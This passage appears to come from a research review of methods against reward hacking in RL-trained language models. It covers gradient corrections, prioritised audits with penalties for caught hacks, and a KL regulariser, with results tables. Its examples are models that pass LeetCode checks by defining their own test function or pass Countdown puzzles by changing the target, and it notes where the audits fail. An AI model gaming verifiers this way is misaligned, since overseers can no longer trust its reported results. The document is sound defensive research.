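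Moya and colleagues remove the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. Let g be the gradient of the pass rate, v the gradient of the probability of the wrong answers that audits have found, and κ the strength of the correction. Training then follows g + u, where

u = −κ [ v − (g · v / ‖g‖²) g ]

The term in brackets is the part of v perpendicular to g, so a small step along u leaves the pass rate unchanged. If the verifier passes every correct answer, the pass rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a wrong answer that passes. Since the pass rate is fixed, any reduction in wrong passes must come with an equal increase in correct answers.

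The guarantee holds only if the audits cover the wrong passes that the policy produces, the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards them, and the verifier has no false negatives. Even then, the pass rate may change in practice, because training takes finite steps based on samples.

The method still worked in the digit-replacement task, where GRPO alone left only 2.2% of answers correct because the model copied a hint. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when every passing answer was audited, and 95.2% when each had a one-in-four chance of being audited. Even at the lower audit rate, the method requires reliable labels for a quarter of the passing answers and a separate gradient calculation. The experiment tested the method only against copied hints.

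### Which answers to audit

Labels can be expensive, so it matters which answers are labeled. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using GRPO in two programming environments. In one, Qwen3-4B solved LeetCode problems and could pass by defining its own test function. In the other, Qwen2.5-3B solved the number puzzles of *Countdown-Code* and could pass by changing the target. Both models already hacked in about a quarter of their answers when the runs started.

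Their method audits the groups with the fewest passes first. In a group of 16 with pass-or-fail marks, an undetected hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if half the group passes and 0 if everyone does. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, so they are slightly smaller than the earlier formula would give.) Auditing a group takes one label for each passing answer, so a label removes the most reinforcement when it is used on a group with few passes. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the labels used this way also found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order.

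The reward for a caught hack matters just as much. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks and twelve ordinary failures. If an audit catches all four hacks and the trainer gives them the same reward as the failures, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. This group then neither reinforces nor discourages hacking, while undetected hacks in other groups are still reinforced.

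To reverse the push, Li and colleagues give a caught hack a reward as far below failure as a pass is above it. If a pass earns r₁ and a failure r₀, the caught hack earns

2r₀ − r₁

For marks of 1 and 0, this is −1. In the example, it changes each hack's advantage from about +1.68 to −1.68. The failures' advantages also change sign, from −0.56 to +0.56, so the update prefers an honest failure to a hack. In the LeetCode task, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5, which makes the penalty −2.5:

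| Answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacking in the last ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 53.4% |
| A third of passes, in random groups | −2.5 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| A third of passes, chosen singly at random | −2.5 | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% |
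| All passing answers | 0.5 | 1.4% to 21.1% |

Li and colleagues found that partial audits failed when they were random, even with the penalty, and when they were well chosen but had no penalty. When they combined well-chosen audits with the penalty and audited a third of the passes, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. This used about half as many labels as random groups did, because the number of passes to audit fell along with the hacking.

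Moya and colleagues found it enough to audit a random quarter of the passing answers. One likely reason for the difference is that their correction acts directly on the gradient and its strength can be adjusted, while a changed reward affects training only through the comparison within a group. The tasks and models also differed, so the two results don't show which method is better.

Stopping the hack did not always make the models more accurate. On held-out LeetCode problems, Li and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between their method and random groups. In one run on the number puzzles, accuracy was 5.3 points higher with their method. On those puzzles, their method also came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by auditing every passing answer, using 28% of the labels. Statistically unbiased corrections based on random audits also suppressed the hack, but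 held-out accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower, apparently because their updates were noisier.

Audits need to cover a minimum share of passes to curb hacking. On LeetCode, auditing a fifth of the passes was enough, but auditing a tenth left hacking above 40% in both runs. With a much heavier penalty, auditing a tenth kept hacking down for about 15 steps before it returned.

Timing probably matters even more for a stock phrase, which can spread until it fills whole groups. If an audit catches every answer in such a group, they all receive the same penalty and every advantage is still zero. Li and colleagues saw this problem begin in runs without the penalty, where hacking spread to groups with many passes, and groups with few passes no longer contained more hacks than others. Audits therefore need to start while some answers still lack the phrase.

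The experiments lasted only 40 steps and assumed a perfect second check. Both exploits involved tampering with a test or a problem, so nobody yet knows how well the method works against exploits that rely on phrases, formats or guessed labels.

### Holding the default behaviour in place

A regulariser needs neither labels nor a second verifier. It penalises changes in the model's behaviour whether or not they are hacks, so Moya and colleagues' result rules out a guarantee that it will work. It can still work if learning the hack changes the starting model more than learning the skill does.

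*The Persona Hierarchy Model* applies this idea to the same LeetCode loophole. Qwen3-4B trained with a prompt that told it to act as a programmer, and the penalty measured how far its answers drifted from the starting model's when that prompt was absent:

penalty = w · KL(current model ‖ starting model), without the training prompt

with w = 0.05. The policy remained freer to change under the training prompt than an ordinary KL penalty would allow. Tested with that prompt, the models gave these results:

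| Training method | Accuracy | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a prompt that invites hacking | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| GRPO with the new regulariser | 44.2% | 0.2% |

When the test prompt forbade hacking, the model hacked in 53.6% of its answers under ordinary GRPO and in 0.0% with the regulariser. The regulariser requires an extra set of answers without the training prompt, which both the current and the starting model must process.

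The regulariser may have worked by keeping the model from sampling the hack often enough to learn it. The untrained model never used this exploit in the tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model directly on examples of hacking, so it didn't need to discover the hack by sampling. Even with a version of the same penalty, this model hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt, though only 10.7% under other prompts.

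It is therefore doubtful that the KL penalty would work as well against common surface patterns. If a phrase appears in 10% of answers before training and in all of them afterwards, with nothing else changed, the KL divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. For a pattern that first appears in one answer in a million, it is about 13.8. The penalty would therefore discourage an empty answer or a bare "Thought Process:" more strongly than a familiar opening, a default label or a short guess. A policy could also use a common phrase under the training prompt while leaving its other behaviour almost unchanged.

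A stronger penalty would suppress common patterns too, but it would also restrict useful learning, as the ordinary KL penalty did. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task would test this directly, because "python" and "Certainly" both do lasting damage there and a correct verifier can measure whether the regulariser preserves the skill.
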